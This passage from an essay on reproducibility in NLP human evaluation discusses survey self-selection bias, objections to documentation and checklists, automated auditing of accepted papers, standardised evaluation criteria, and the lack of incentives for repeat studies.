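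The survey probably overstates how careful researchers are. In 2024, 66 per cent of respondents said that they always or frequently release full details of their human evaluations, including the interface and the instructions. (The paper's text links this figure to a different question, but the counts belong to this one.) In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, however, only 28 per cent of papers included an image or the code of the interface. People who care about reproducibility are more likely to answer a survey about it, and many respondents worked on resources and evaluation. Some may remember their habits as better than they were.

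Thomson and colleagues argue that self-selection matters less when measuring changes over time. That is true if the same kinds of people answered in both years, but the surveys were matched only on field and student status. If ReproHum had interested more people in taking part in 2024, awareness would appear to rise even if the field as a whole had not changed.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that documentation slows down fast-moving work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* accepts that researchers revising a model quickly may reasonably put speed first, but argues that any human evaluation needs basic documentation and that authors should be open about what they left out. A sensible rule would be to match the effort to the claim. Colleagues informally comparing drafts of a system don't need a preregistration. When a paper claims that one system is better than another, it is reasonable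 to expect a paragraph of documentation and a file of ratings.

Another objection is that checklists achieve little because authors fill them in and nobody audits them. ACL Rolling Review reports that some authors answer "yes" to every question, even irrelevant ones. Rejecting papers and making checklists public partly address this. Auditing a whole conference is also possible, at least for simple matters. In 2026, the ACL used an automated system to check the references in papers it had accepted, and rejected over 100 that cited non-existent literature after human experts confirmed the results (ACL, 2026). It is much harder to check whether instructions are clear enough to follow than whether a reference exists. But language models already extract some reporting details about as reliably as people do, so a program could flag papers that don't give the number of evaluators, and a person could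 check them.

Standardisation also carries a risk, because if every team asks the same question on the same scale, their results will be comparable but will share any faults in the question. Belz and colleagues reply that QCET is descriptive, recording the criteria researchers already use and leaving them to choose the criterion, scale and panel. This answers only part of the objection, since a list based on current practice will include some poor criteria, and busy researchers may treat the model questions as defaults.

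Hullman (2026) makes a related argument about automated peer review in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. Hullman accepts that checks for preregistration or reproducibility can help reviewers, but objects to treating them as necessary and sufficient signs of good science, because their theoretical basis is contested or incomplete. For example, a preregistered study can still ask a useless question. Hullman's argument is a good reason not to reject papers automatically for lacking a preregistration, but it isn't a reason to avoid preregistering.

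Finally, repeat studies bring researchers little credit. Of the 72 people in the 2024 survey who had run a human evaluation but never tried to repeat one, 23 said that such work would be difficult to publish. ARR lists reproduction studies among the contributions it accepts and tells reviewers to consider them fairly. Conferences could also reserve places for reproductions, and 64 per cent of all respondents said that they would submit more if this happened. But more of the 72 cited lack of time (37) or lack of funding (29) than difficulty in publishing. ReproNLP already offered a place to publish, yet in 2025 nobody outside ReproHum submitted a repeat study. Reserved places would therefore probably achieve little without money to pay evaluators.
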